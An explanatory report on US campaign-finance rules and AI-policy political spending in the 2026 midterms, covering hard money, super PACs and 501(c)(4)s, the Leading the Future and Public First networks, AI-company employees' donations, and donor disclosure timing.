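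Recode's *Tech employees are much more liberal than their employers* (2018) found the same gap across the technology industry. Over 85% of internet company employees' gifts went to Democrats, while more than half of tech company PACs' gifts went to Republicans. Michael Malbin, a political scientist, told Recode that company PACs want to "preserve access" to lawmakers and aren't trying to change who wins. In the 2014 midterms, 90% of corporate PAC money went to sitting members of Congress.

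For someone who cares about AI safety, access to Republicans may be worth paying for, since Democrats will need some Republican votes to pass a law in the Senate. But a direct gift is a better way for employees to help elect a particular candidate. They can do both, because a gift to AnthroPAC doesn't count against the $7,000 they may give each candidate unless they direct it to that candidate.

### Why campaigns prefer hard money

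A super PAC cannot ask the campaign which voters it needs to reach or which message is working, so it has to guess, and a bad guess can hurt the candidate. Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates usually want their own campaign fully funded first and outside help second. Steinhauser now runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI. His account fits candidates' incentives, but it is one practitioner's view.

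Hard money can also pay for things that outside groups cannot easily provide, such as campaign staff, rallies and the candidate's travel. Outside groups have overheads, and Transformer reported that a significant part of super PAC money goes to high salaries.

Campaigns also pay less for television and radio advertising. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, stations must charge candidates the lowest rate that any commercial advertiser pays for a comparable slot. Super PACs have no such right and pay much more, according to Covington. The rule does not cover online advertising or mail, so it helps most in races where campaigns rely on television.

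Candidates' lower ad rates complicate comparisons between their spending and that of outside groups. KJZZ's *Democrats — and Elon Musk — continue to dominate midterm campaign fundraising* (2026) reported that from July to September, Democratic or independent candidates in the 13 closest Senate races raised nearly five times as much as their Republican opponents. Republican outside groups, however, outspent Democratic ones on the air. A $1 million Republican lead in outside spending would have bought less airtime than the same lead in candidates' own spending.

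A strong first quarter can also bring endorsements and more gifts, because party officials, unions and other donors look at quarterly totals when they decide whether a candidate has a chance. The name of EMILYs List, which supports Democratic women who favour abortion rights, stands for "Early Money Is Like Yeast". The number of donors can matter too. The Daily Beast's *Dem Stars Cash in on Trump Backlash With Fund-Raising Bonanza* reported that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, announced more than 1.3 million contributors along with his total of over $134 million. His campaign added that 97% of the contributions were for $100 or less.

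Raising $200,000 from AI researchers may make a candidate look viable, but the campaign cannot present the money as grassroots support, and rivals can use it to call the candidate a tool of Silicon Valley.

### What *NRSC v. FEC* changed

Parties have long been allowed to spend money on a race in consultation with their own candidate, for example on an advertisement the candidate helped plan. Until June 2026, federal law capped this spending at $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and $130,600 to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. On 30 June the Supreme Court struck down these caps by six votes to three in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*.

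The Court had upheld the caps in 2001, reasoning that a donor who had reached the limit for a candidate could give a large sum to the party, which would spend it as the candidate wished. In the new ruling, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the government may limit political money only to prevent the exchange of money for official favours, or the appearance of it. He found that other rules already guard against such deals. Caps on gifts to candidates remain, the FEC publishes who gave to the party, and money a donor gives a party for a particular candidate counts against the donor's cap for that candidate. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) sets out this reasoning.

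This argument is weakest where it relies on the rule on directing gifts. The rule covers a donor who tells the party where the money should go, but a donor and a party official may reach an understanding without stating it. The majority answers that such a gift is still a step removed from a bribe and that the public can see it.

Democratic committees asked the Court to keep the caps, while the Trump administration joined Republicans in opposing them, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits*. The party committees' finances gave both sides a practical interest in the result. At the end of May, the three main Republican committees had $256 million in cash, while their Democratic counterparts had about $126 million in cash and more than $18 million in debt, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court strikes down curbs on coordinated campaign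 spending*.

The ruling makes party committees more attractive to large donors. In 2025–26 a person could give a national party committee $44,300 a year, or $88,600 over the cycle, but only $7,000 to a candidate. The party can now spend all of it in consultation with its candidates. Covington expects more pressure on rich donors to give parties the maximum, and more joint fundraising committees, which take one large cheque and divide it among a party and several campaigns.

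The ruling is much less useful to a donor who wants to elect someone because of their views on AI. It concerns party spending on candidates in general elections, whereas Bores needed help in a primary against other Democrats. If the donor tells the party whom to help, the gift counts toward the $7,000 limit, and party committees care mainly about winning seats. If parties now pay for more advertising in close general elections, a hard-money gift to a candidate in one of those races may become slightly less valuable, because the campaign needs it less.

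How much the parties gain depends partly on what they pay for advertising. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, has said that ads parties plan with candidates qualify for the candidates' low rates. The Justice Department argued the opposite in the case, and no court has settled the question. The FEC doesn't have enough commissioners to issue binding rules or formal advice on the ruling.

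The Supreme Court's decision on coordinated party spending did not directly loosen the rules for super PACs. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Invalidates Limits On Political Party Coordinated Expenditures* explains that the Court did not rule on coordination by outside groups. If a super PAC plans its advertising with a campaign, the spending still counts as an illegal contribution.

### How much employees of AI companies gave

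Transformer searched FEC filings for donors who named an AI company as their employer. By the end of March 2026, it counted 302 gifts from Anthropic employees to campaigns, worth more than $880,000. Donors gave over $12,500 each on average, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees had made 162 gifts worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety.

The three largest Anthropic donors gave more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, together about a third of the Anthropic total. Because a donor can give each candidate at most $7,000, the largest donor must have supported at least 21 candidates. The median Anthropic donor gave $6,500 in total, close to the maximum for a single candidate.

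Transformer based these figures on the employer that each donor or campaign reported, and found that filings listed one person under OpenAI for $17,500 of gifts made after that person had moved to Anthropic. The figures also omit some gifts from people who gave a campaign $200 or less in total. They cover gifts to all federal candidates, whatever the donor's reason. Bores and Scott Wiener, the two largest recipients of Anthropic employees' money, together received about a third of the $880,000, and some of the rest may have had nothing to do with AI.

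Transformer's tracker has newer figures but covers fewer candidates. In mid-October it listed gifts by Anthropic employees to only seven. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the tracker collects FEC filings every six hours, matches employers' names and traces gifts made through platforms such as ActBlue to the final recipient. The table adds up the money by type of recipient.

| Recipients of Anthropic employees' gifts | Number of gifts | Total |
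|---|---|---|
| Seven candidates' campaigns | 255 | $780,162 |
| AnthroPAC | 384 | $360,074 |
| Four super PACs | 15 | about $4.1 million |

The $780,162 is lower than the earlier $880,000 because it leaves out every other candidate, so it does not mean that giving fell. Gifts to Bores rose from $186,000 to $263,000 between the two counts. The number of donors is harder to update than the amounts, because filings sometimes list the same person under different versions of their name.

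Fifteen gifts to super PACs totaled more than five times as much as the 255 gifts to campaigns. Even at the company whose staff are best known for hard money, most of the money in the tracker came from a few people who gave to outside groups.

The Western Journal's second-quarter figures also can't simply be added to the earlier totals. The article reports that Anthropic employees gave about $1.6 million, including a single $500,000 gift to a super PAC. For OpenAI, it lists about $71,000 in individual contributions separately from about $225,000 to political committees. If the $71,000 went to campaigns, OpenAI employees' hard-money giving had reached roughly $370,000 by the end of June. Google employees gave over $608,000 that quarter, but the article does not establish how many of them worked on AI.

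These sums are tiny compared with the more than $15 billion that federal candidates, parties and committees raised in the 2026 cycle, according to KJZZ. They matter only because the donors concentrated them on a few races.

### How many donors match $8 million

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. To raise the same amount for a primary, a campaign would need 2,286 donors giving $3,500 each, or 2,381 if they all gave by card through ActBlue, which deducts a fee. The roughly 70 Anthropic employees in Transformer's first count could have given $245,000, about 3% of the total. At $46 each, the average gift to Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign in Georgia, it would take about 174,000 gifts.

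The campaign would need less than $8 million to buy the same amount of television time. If the super PAC spent all its money on television and paid twice the candidate's rate, the campaign could match it with $4 million, or 1,143 donors giving $3,500 each. Candidates have no right to a discount on online advertising or mail, so matching that spending would still take close to 2,286 donors.

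## How money moves through super PACs and advocacy non-profits

A campaign needs more than 2,000 donors to raise $8 million for a primary, but a super PAC can raise it from one. Two court decisions in 2010 made this legal. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on corporations and unions paying for independent expenditures. It reasoned that spending done without a candidate's involvement cannot be part of a deal for political favours, and that any gratitude or access it earns is not corruption. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington held that gifts to groups that only spend independently cannot corrupt either, so the government may not cap them. These groups became known as super PACs.

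Critics reply that a candidate who knows who paid for $5 million of helpful advertising has a reason to please that person, even if the two never spoke. The courts' answer depends on the spending being truly independent, so the rule that defines independence is important.

### What counts as coordination

The FEC's test has three parts, and an advertisement counts as coordinated only if it meets all of them.

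- **Payment:** someone other than the campaign pays for the advertisement.
- **Content:** the advertisement urges people to vote for or against a candidate, reuses the campaign's own material, or names a House or Senate candidate to voters in the district or state within 90 days of the election.
- **Conduct:** the campaign asks for the advertisement or agrees to it, takes part in decisions about it, or discusses its plans in detail with the group. It is also enough if a consultant or former staff member who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days uses its private plans to make the advertisement.

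A super PAC breaks the law with any coordinated advertisement, however little it costs, because the advertisement counts as a gift to the candidate.

If a super PAC ran a television advertisement in Manhattan in June 2026 urging people to vote for Alex Bores, the advertisement would meet the first two parts of the test, so its legality would depend on conduct. It would be illegal if Bores's campaign manager had phoned the super PAC to ask for it. It would be legal if the super PAC had taken the idea from Bores's website, because the FEC does not count a campaign's request to the general public, and outside groups may use public information.

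Many campaigns therefore publish their requests on their websites in a short message inside a red border, a practice known as redboxing. They typically write that voters "need to see", "hear" or "read" something, which consultants understand as requests for television, radio and mail. They may also describe the voters to reach, and they often post photographs and video nearby. A super PAC that copies this material may break the rule on reusing campaign material, so filming its own version is safer.

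Redboxing reduces the guesswork that makes campaigns prefer hard money, but opponents and journalists can also read the posted guidance. Campaigns therefore have good reason to leave out private polling and late changes of plan.

A campaign and a super PAC may also plan door-to-door canvassing together, because the FEC advised in March 2024 that the test does not cover it. A candidate may speak at a super PAC's fundraising event but may ask each person for no more than $5,000.

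### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC could not enforce any of this during the 2026 elections. It needs four of its six members to act, but it has had fewer since May 2025 and now has only two, both Democrats. Staff can still publish reports, answer questions and accept complaints, but the commission cannot open investigations, impose fines or write rules. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) found that the FEC had closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties in the 12 months before it lost its quorum. The commission has resolved no cases since, and its backlog doubled to 307 in a year.

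Adav Noti is a former FEC lawyer who now runs the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter enforcement. He told CBS News that the lack of enforcement has led to "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see", and added that the FEC rarely acted quickly even with a full commission.

The FEC may soon regain its quorum. On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee voted along party lines to send two Republican nominees to the full Senate, and Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, expects the Senate to confirm them before Democrats take control in January. The FEC would then have four members, so both Democrats and both Republicans would have to agree before it could punish anyone. It has five years to act on a violation, so it could still pursue those from the 2026 primaries, but nearly a third of its existing cases are close to that limit. The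 Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations without waiting for the FEC.

### The Leading the Future network

Leading the Future passes donors' money to affiliates, which buy advertisements. One affiliate, Think Big, backs or opposes Democrats, and another, American Mission, backs Republicans. The network copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist.

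Four people have given the Leading the Future network $75 million, about 99% of its money from named donors. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and again on 11 February 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025.

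The other named donors gave much less:

- Ron Conway, the founder of the investment firm SV Angel, gave Think Big $500,000.
- Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave American Mission $250,000 through Lonsdale Enterprises.
- Perplex AI gave Leading the Future $100,000. Transformer reported that this is a technically separate entity from the AI company Perplexity, which is a government contractor and so may not give.

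Conway and Lonsdale gave directly to the affiliates, which guarantees that their money helps only one party, while donors to the lead committee let its managers decide which party benefits. Conway has since distanced himself from the network. In mid-October his spokesman said he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a republished Bloomberg article.

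The super PAC Leading the Future told the New York Times in February 2026 that the Brockmans would give another $25 million by the end of March, but the money never came. In June Greg Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff that the super PAC had become a distraction for the company and that he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of the decision only when the Times reported the message on 30 September (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

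OpenAI employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Ten days before Brockman's message, OpenAI had announced that no outside political group spoke for it. Pressure from staff may not have been his only reason, since he had said in May that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, counted $50 million in gifts from the couple to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. About half went to each.

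Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The super PACs' filings show about $76 million from named donors. The Brockmans' missing second gift of $25 million would account for part of the gap. The rest may consist of other promises or of undisclosed gifts to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4).

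Leading the Future pays for some of Build American AI's work, but it could have given the group at most $1.4 million by the end of March. The super PAC had spent $24.4 million in total by then, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*, and $23 million of that had gone to its other affiliates, including $3 million to a Florida committee for state races.

The network's filings reveal less about where the money goes. The network has paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the news site The Intercept. FEC filings show payments to those companies but may not show whom the companies paid. A watchdog argues that this breaks the disclosure rules. Bloomberg (2026) reported a complaint about the network's transparency in May. The super PACs denied wrongdoing, and the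 FEC cannot currently settle the dispute.

### The Public First network

In the Public First network, a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action passes money to three super PACs. Its leaders are former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. Carson also leads Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC for Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, the one for Republicans. The third super PAC, Public First, works with both parties and mostly passes its money to the other two.

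Most of the super PACs' money comes from Public First Action, so their filings do not show the original donors. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* shows that the committee had raised $20.7 million by 30 September 2026, including $15.4 million from Public First Action and about $4 million from the Public First super PAC. The dated transfers in Citation Needed's *Public First* imply that Public First Action had sent about $6 million to the other two super PACs by mid-April. Public First Action had therefore given super PACs at least $21 million by the end of September.

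The Public First super PAC, by contrast, names its donors. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who gave it $500,000 early in 2026, told Transformer he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Dario Amodei, Peter Lofgren and Jan Leike have since given the network more than he did. The table lists the largest gifts from individuals to Public First between April and June.

| Donor | Employer | Date | Gift to Public First |
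|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic (chief executive) | 4 May 2026 | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | 8 June 2026 | $999,900 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | 11 June 2026 | $500,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | 8 June 2026 | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | 10 June 2026 | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | April to June 2026 | $250,000 |

Leike also gave $100,000 to each of the two party committees, which brought his total to $600,000.

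Public First raised about $3.4 million between April and June and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy in the same period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Jobs and Democracy was then spending heavily to support Bores before his primary on 23 June. Anyone can trace Amodei's $1 million, because Jobs and Democracy's filing lists Public First and Public First's filing lists Amodei. Most of the network's money can be traced back only as far as Public First Action.

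### Anthropic's restricted gifts

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that both were only for the group's public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence any federal, state or local election.

Anthropic had not mentioned this restriction in February. Prominent news articles then indicated that its money would pay for the super PACs, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action publicly corrected them until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction in April. Describing the super PACs as funded by the company is therefore misleading, because it has given them nothing, although its employees have given them about $3.4 million.

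The restriction probably has less effect than it seems to, because Anthropic's gifts can free other donors' money for elections. If Public First Action had planned to spend $40 million on public education anyway, the gifts would free $40 million. They may also let the group do more election work under tax law, since a 501(c)(4) can't make that work its main activity and Anthropic's money pays for its other work.

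The restriction would limit election spending only if other donors gave less than the group wanted to spend on elections. Public First Action's own figures imply that other donors had given about $60 million by the end of June, nearly three times what it is known to have sent to its super PACs by September.

### Money in and money out

The table shows what each committee received, what it passed to other committees and what it spent on independent expenditures. It combines the two trackers' figures with Axios' reports on the quarterly filings. Adding up the second column would count some money twice, because a transfer from one committee counts as income for the committee that receives it.

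| Committee | Money in | Passed to other committees | Independent expenditures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.5M by 31 March 2026 | $43M by 30 June | None by 22 November |
| Think Big | $20.5M by 30 June | None known | $18.5M by 22 November |
| American Mission | $20.3M by 30 June | None known | $16.3M by 22 November |
| Building the Future | None by 30 September | None known | $2.5M by 1 December |
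| Build American AI | Not public | Not public | Not known |
| Public First Action | Over $80M by 30 June, by its own count, plus $20M in July | At least $21M by 30 September | Not known |
| Public First | $4.9M by 30 June | $4.3M by 30 June | None by 22 October |
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.7M by 30 September | None known | $18.5M by 1 December |
| Defending Our Values | At least $5.1M by 22 October | None known | $7.4M by 22 October |

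The dates differ because super PACs must report large independent expenditures within a day or two but report gifts only at set intervals. Their post-election reports, due on 3 December, cover gifts up to 23 November. These reports should show who funded Building the Future, a late addition to the Leading the Future network that began advertising in mid-October and spent all its money on one Senate candidate in South Carolina. Defending Our Values spent $7.4 million, so it must have received more than the $5.1 million in the table.

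Leading the Future's affiliates spent about $37 million on independent expenditures, compared with about $26 million for the Public First super PACs. In total spending, however, Public First's network ranks higher. After the election, Bloomberg reported totals of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, although the second figure is the group's own. These totals are higher than the table's figures partly because FEC records leave out state races. The totals probably also include issue advertising, which praises or criticises politicians without asking for votes.

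Non-profits often have to report issue advertising, which avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", only as part of their yearly tax returns, according to NOTUS. Television and radio advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election are an exception. In July, Public First Action announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress, more than twice what its network had spent on independent expenditures for Republicans by 22 October. The group may have spent some of the money on issue advertising, or it may not have spent it all.

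A super PAC can keep money it has not spent by election day. The Leading the Future network reported about $34 million in cash shortly before the election and had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October. It intends to continue in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch article.

### Dream NYC, Guardrails Alliance and Meta's committees

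Dream NYC was a super PAC that supported only Bores. Its largest donor was Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, who gave it $790,000, about 113 times the $7,000 he could legally give Bores's campaign. Transformer's *Anthropic* lists $240,000 under "Daniel Ziegler" and $550,000 under "Ziegler Daniel", so a quick search can miss most of his giving. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works at OpenAI, gave $200,000. Transformer's *Dream NYC* lists $100,000 from Dylan Mavrides of the trading firm Jane Street. By 4 June the group had spent about $582,000 on independent expenditures.

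Transformer reported that a government accountability group had raised concerns that Dream NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign might point to illegal coordination. Close ties alone do not meet the FEC's test for coordination. A complaint would need evidence of conduct, such as the campaign privately asking for an advertisement or a former staff member using the campaign's unpublished plans. Without a quorum, the FEC could not investigate whether any such conduct occurred.

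Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) lists its supporters as including union members, AI safety researchers, progressives and John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Two OpenAI employees gave it a total of $205,000. It had almost $400,000 in cash at the end of June, after spending about $285,000 to support Bores.

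Guardrails Alliance later spent more than $1 million against two congressional candidates, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, whom American Mission had supported. Guardrails Alliance has wider aims than Public First, since it also campaigns for workers' rights and against billionaires' influence on elections. A donor who cares only about AI safety would be funding those causes too.

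Meta has concentrated on state elections, where many AI laws begin. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project. Meta and Google also set up California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for candidates to California's legislature.

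These are planned sums, and actual spending was still below them in August. By then the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, had counted more than $20 million of AI money in state races, mostly from Meta and Google. Committees that work only on state races generally report to state agencies, so trackers that use FEC data miss much of this spending.

### Two gifts of $10,000

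Suppose two donors each give $10,000 on 1 August 2026, one to Public First Action and the other to Jobs and Democracy. Carson helps run both groups.

| | Public First Action | Jobs and Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the money | The non-profit's leaders | The super PAC's leaders |
| What it may buy | Lobbying, polling, public education, issue advertising, some election work and transfers to super PACs | Mainly independent expenditures, with the polling, staff and legal advice behind them |
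| What it may not buy | Gifts to federal candidates or coordinated advertising | Gifts to federal candidates or coordinated advertising |
| Who learns the donor's name | Usually only the group and anyone it or the donor tells | Anyone who reads the super PAC's filing |

Public First Action might spend an unrestricted $10,000 gift on a lobbyist in Washington or pass it to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy. Its known transfers to super PACs by September equal about a third of the unrestricted money it had raised by June, so on average about $3,500 of such a gift would have gone to super PACs. This estimate is rough because the group may have raised and transferred more than these figures include.

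If Public First Action did pass the money on, Jobs and Democracy's filing would list the payment from Public First Action but not the donor. Public First Action's 2026 tax return, due in May 2027 at the earliest, would give only its total income. In 2020, the IRS stopped requiring 501(c)(4)s to report their donors' names to it. A donor who gives specifically to pay for election advertising can lose this anonymity.

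Jobs and Democracy would have to report the second donor's name, employer and gift date in its filing due on 15 October. It has already reported these details for a $10,000 gift from Steven Adler of Clear-Eyed AI. About 81% of the super PAC's independent expenditures supported Bores, but he had lost by August, so the second donor's $10,000 could only help in later races. One was in Colorado's 8th district, where the super PAC spent about $599,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans.

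Neither donor could choose which race their money went to. A company that gives $20 million can insist on conditions, but someone who gives $10,000 must in practice trust the group's judgement. The gift to Public First Action is more flexible, because the group can still spend it on lobbying when the new Congress takes up a federal AI law in 2027. The gift to Jobs and Democracy better suits a donor who wants to affect elections and doesn't mind being named.

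## What becomes public about a donor

Anyone who gives more than $200 to a federal campaign, PAC or super PAC is permanently listed in a public database, while someone who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) is usually not publicly named. Critics have accused both AI networks of secrecy, although the networks conceal different information.

### Gifts to campaigns and PACs

A committee must report the name, mailing address, occupation and employer of every donor who gives it more than $200 in total. According to eCFR's *Reports by Political Committees and Other Persons*, a campaign adds up a donor's gifts over the whole election cycle, while other committees start again each January. If someone gives Alex Bores's campaign $150 in December 2025 and $150 in January 2026, the campaign must list the donor because the gifts total $300. A super PAC that receives the same two gifts may leave the donor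 out because neither year's total passes $200.

The $200 threshold does not rise with inflation. When Congress wrote the disclosure law in the mid-1970s, $200 was worth nearly $1,000 in 2021 money, and nobody could look up a neighbour's gifts online, according to Political Law Briefing's *FEC Cracks Down on Use of Contributor Data* (2021).

Donations made through ActBlue or WinRed become public even when they are under $200, because both platforms are registered as PACs and report every gift they pass on. A $25 gift to Bores through ActBlue therefore appears under the donor's name in ActBlue's filings, even though Bores's campaign doesn't have to list it. A small cheque sent straight to the campaign normally stays out of the public record, unless the campaign chooses to list it.

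### How long a gift stays hidden

The FEC must publish each report within 48 hours of receiving it, so the delay before a gift becomes public comes mostly from the filing schedule. For New York's primary on 23 June 2026, the FEC's *Congressional pre-election reporting dates (2026)* gives 11 June as the deadline for the last full report, which covered gifts up to 3 June. From 4 to 20 June, campaigns had to report any gift of $1,000 or more within 48 hours, a rule that does not apply to super PACs.

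On 8 June, 15 days before the primary, Peter Lofgren and Jan Leike of Anthropic gave $999,900 and $400,000 respectively to the Public First super PAC, which was then helping to pay for advertisements supporting Bores. Their gifts became public when Public First filed its report on 15 July, 22 days after Bores lost. If either had given Bores's campaign $3,500, the maximum for the primary, on the same day, the campaign would have had to report it by 10 June.

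Dario Amodei's $1 million took longer to become public. He gave it on 4 May, well before the cut-off for the June report, but it too first appeared on 15 July, according to 장 (2026), *앤트로픽 CEO, ‘AI 규제’ 슈퍼팩에 거액 기부*, a Korean newspaper article. American readers learned of it a day later from articles such as Baeza Garcia (2026), *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. The delay probably arose because a super PAC must file a pre-primary report only if it spends money on that primary, and Public First passed its money on without buying any advertisements. Jobs and Democracy did spend on the race, but its report would have named Public First as the source, not Amodei.

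The table shows when a gift made on 8 June 2026 had to become public.

| Gift on 8 June 2026 | Where the donor's name appears | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| $3,500 to Bores's campaign | The campaign's 48-hour notice | 10 June |
| $250 to Bores's campaign by cheque | The campaign's quarterly report | 15 July |
| $10,000 to a super PAC that files quarterly | The super PAC's quarterly report | 15 July |
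| $10,000 to a super PAC that files monthly | The super PAC's monthly report | 20 July |
| $10,000 to a 501(c)(4), with no instructions | Nowhere | None |

Super PACs must report their spending much faster. A super PAC that spends $10,000 on a race must report it within 48 hours, and in the last 20 days before the vote it must report every further $1,000 within 24 hours. Voters in Manhattan could therefore see within a day or two how much Jobs and Democracy was spending on Bores, but not who had paid for it.

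Some groups time their fundraising around these deadlines. Lead Left PAC, a super PAC with no connection to AI policy, spent over $2.4 million on Democratic primaries in 2026 and arranged its filings so that its donors would become public only after the votes. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* acknowledges that this is legal.

### Finding a donor

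Anyone can search the FEC's website for gifts by donor name, employer, city or date. Searching for "Anthropic" as the employer brings up gifts from the company's staff, even if the searcher doesn't know any of their names.

Transformer's tracker automates this search, using the regular reports of campaigns and PACs and the fast reports on independent expenditures. When a committee corrects a report, the tracker replaces the old version with the new one. Transformer doesn't list the 48-hour notices among the forms it processes. If the tracker leaves them out, a large gift to a campaign in the last days before a primary would appear on the FEC's website weeks before it appeared in the tracker.

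The employer field is the weakest part of the data because it depends on what donors write. According to the FEC's *Sale or use of contributor information* (2018), a committee must ask for the employer and, if the donor leaves it blank, ask once more within 30 days. After that, it may file the report with the field blank. Donors may also name an old employer, and a search by company misses spouses who work elsewhere.

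Counts can be wrong even when the names are right. *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site that compares news coverage, found that outlets disagreed over whether four or five Anthropic employees had given to Public First and whether the total was $1.26 million or $2.2 million. The Korean article counts five employees, excluding Amodei, and a total of $2,154,900. The four gifts of $250,000 or more add up to $2,149,900, so the fifth employee gave $5,000, which is easy to overlook.

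Campaign Legal Center (2026) seems to have made a larger mistake in a complaint to the FEC about the Leading the Future network. It listed $25 million from Marc Andreessen, $25 million from Ben Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm, and put the network's funding at over $125 million. Leading the Future had reported only $75.5 million by the end of March. The complaint probably counted the same $50 million twice, because the FEC requires a partnership's gift to appear under both the firm's name and the partners' names.

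A donor who finds a mistake can ask the committee to file a corrected report. The FEC then updates its database but keeps the original report on the public record.

### What others may do with the data

Federal law forbids selling donors' details from FEC reports, or using them for commercial purposes or to ask for money, including for charity. Public First Action would break the law if it copied the names of Anthropic employees from Bores's reports and asked them for gifts. The FEC has also told an advocacy group that it may not use the reports to contact donors at all. In *AO 2021-05*, the FEC barred a company from using records of people's gifts to score lists of voters.

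Committees can catch offenders by adding up to ten invented donors to each FEC report, with real addresses that the committee controls. If a fundraising letter arrives for one of them, the committee knows that someone has copied its list.

The ban doesn't apply to news articles, books or academic research unless their main purpose is to sell something or raise money, so Transformer's tracker should be exempt. Campaigns may also sell or rent their own lists of supporters, so donors can receive requests from groups they have never heard of without anyone having broken the law.

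The rule protects donors from fundraisers and salespeople, but it does little to stop a journalist, colleague or government official from looking up a name. The possible effect on their careers is a reason for some people to give to a 501(c)(4) instead.

### What a 501(c)(4) must reveal

A 501(c)(4) files a yearly tax return that anyone may read. It lists the group's income, spending, officers, grants and largest contractors, and the size of each gift of $5,000 or more, but not the donor's name. Anthropic's two gifts of $20 million should therefore be easy to spot on Public First Action's return for 2026, which will also show how many other large donors the group had. The group can delay that return until November 2027, a year after the election.

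The IRS stopped collecting these donors' names in 2020. This did not directly reduce what the public could see, because the IRS had never released the names. The groups must still keep them in their own records. But the change made it harder for the IRS to notice, for example, that foreign money was behind a group's political work.

The returns of American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) set up in 2022, show how useful these documents can be. Nathan Leamer, who now runs Build American AI, ran the group's technology policy campaign project. American Resolve received $505,000 from unnamed donors in 2022. It paid about 75% of its spending that year, and 86% the next, to Targeted Victory, the Republican consulting firm where its founder was a vice president. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* drew on the returns to report this. The group's 2024 return gave only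 a total, $157,500.

Outsiders can hardly check a group's claims about its size until its tax return becomes public. In March 2026 Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports President Trump's AI policy, claimed to have $100 million to spend. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported finding no record of any spending in federal or state filings. The money may never have existed, or the group may have been saving it or spending it on something that leaves no public record.

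### When a 501(c)(4) must name its donors

A 501(c)(4) has to disclose more about its donors when it buys election advertising itself. An FEC rule used to require such a group to name only the donors who had paid for the advertisement it was reporting. Few donors give money for a specific advertisement, so the groups named almost nobody. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog, challenged the rule after Crossroads GPS, a conservative 501(c)(4), spent money on Ohio's 2012 Senate race without naming its donors.

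In *CREW v. FEC* (2020), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule because it required less disclosure than the statute. A group that pays for independent expenditures must now name anyone who gave it more than $200 to influence federal elections, even if the donor had no particular advertisement in mind. A group that runs television or radio advertisements naming a candidate shortly before an election must name donors who gave at least $1,000 for that purpose.

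These rules depend on what the donor intended, which outsiders rarely know. Campaign Legal Center (2021) accused the group Big Tent Project of hiding donors who had paid for its independent expenditures. Such a complaint can succeed only if investigators obtain the group's records, which the FEC can't demand without a quorum.

Suppose three people each gave Public First Action $50,000 in May 2026.

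- The first donor gives no instructions, and the group doesn't have to name them.
- The second asks the group to buy advertisements supporting Bores. If the group buys them itself, it must name the donor.
- The third asks the group to pass the money to Jobs and Democracy. If it does so under its own name, both may break the ban on giving in another person's name.

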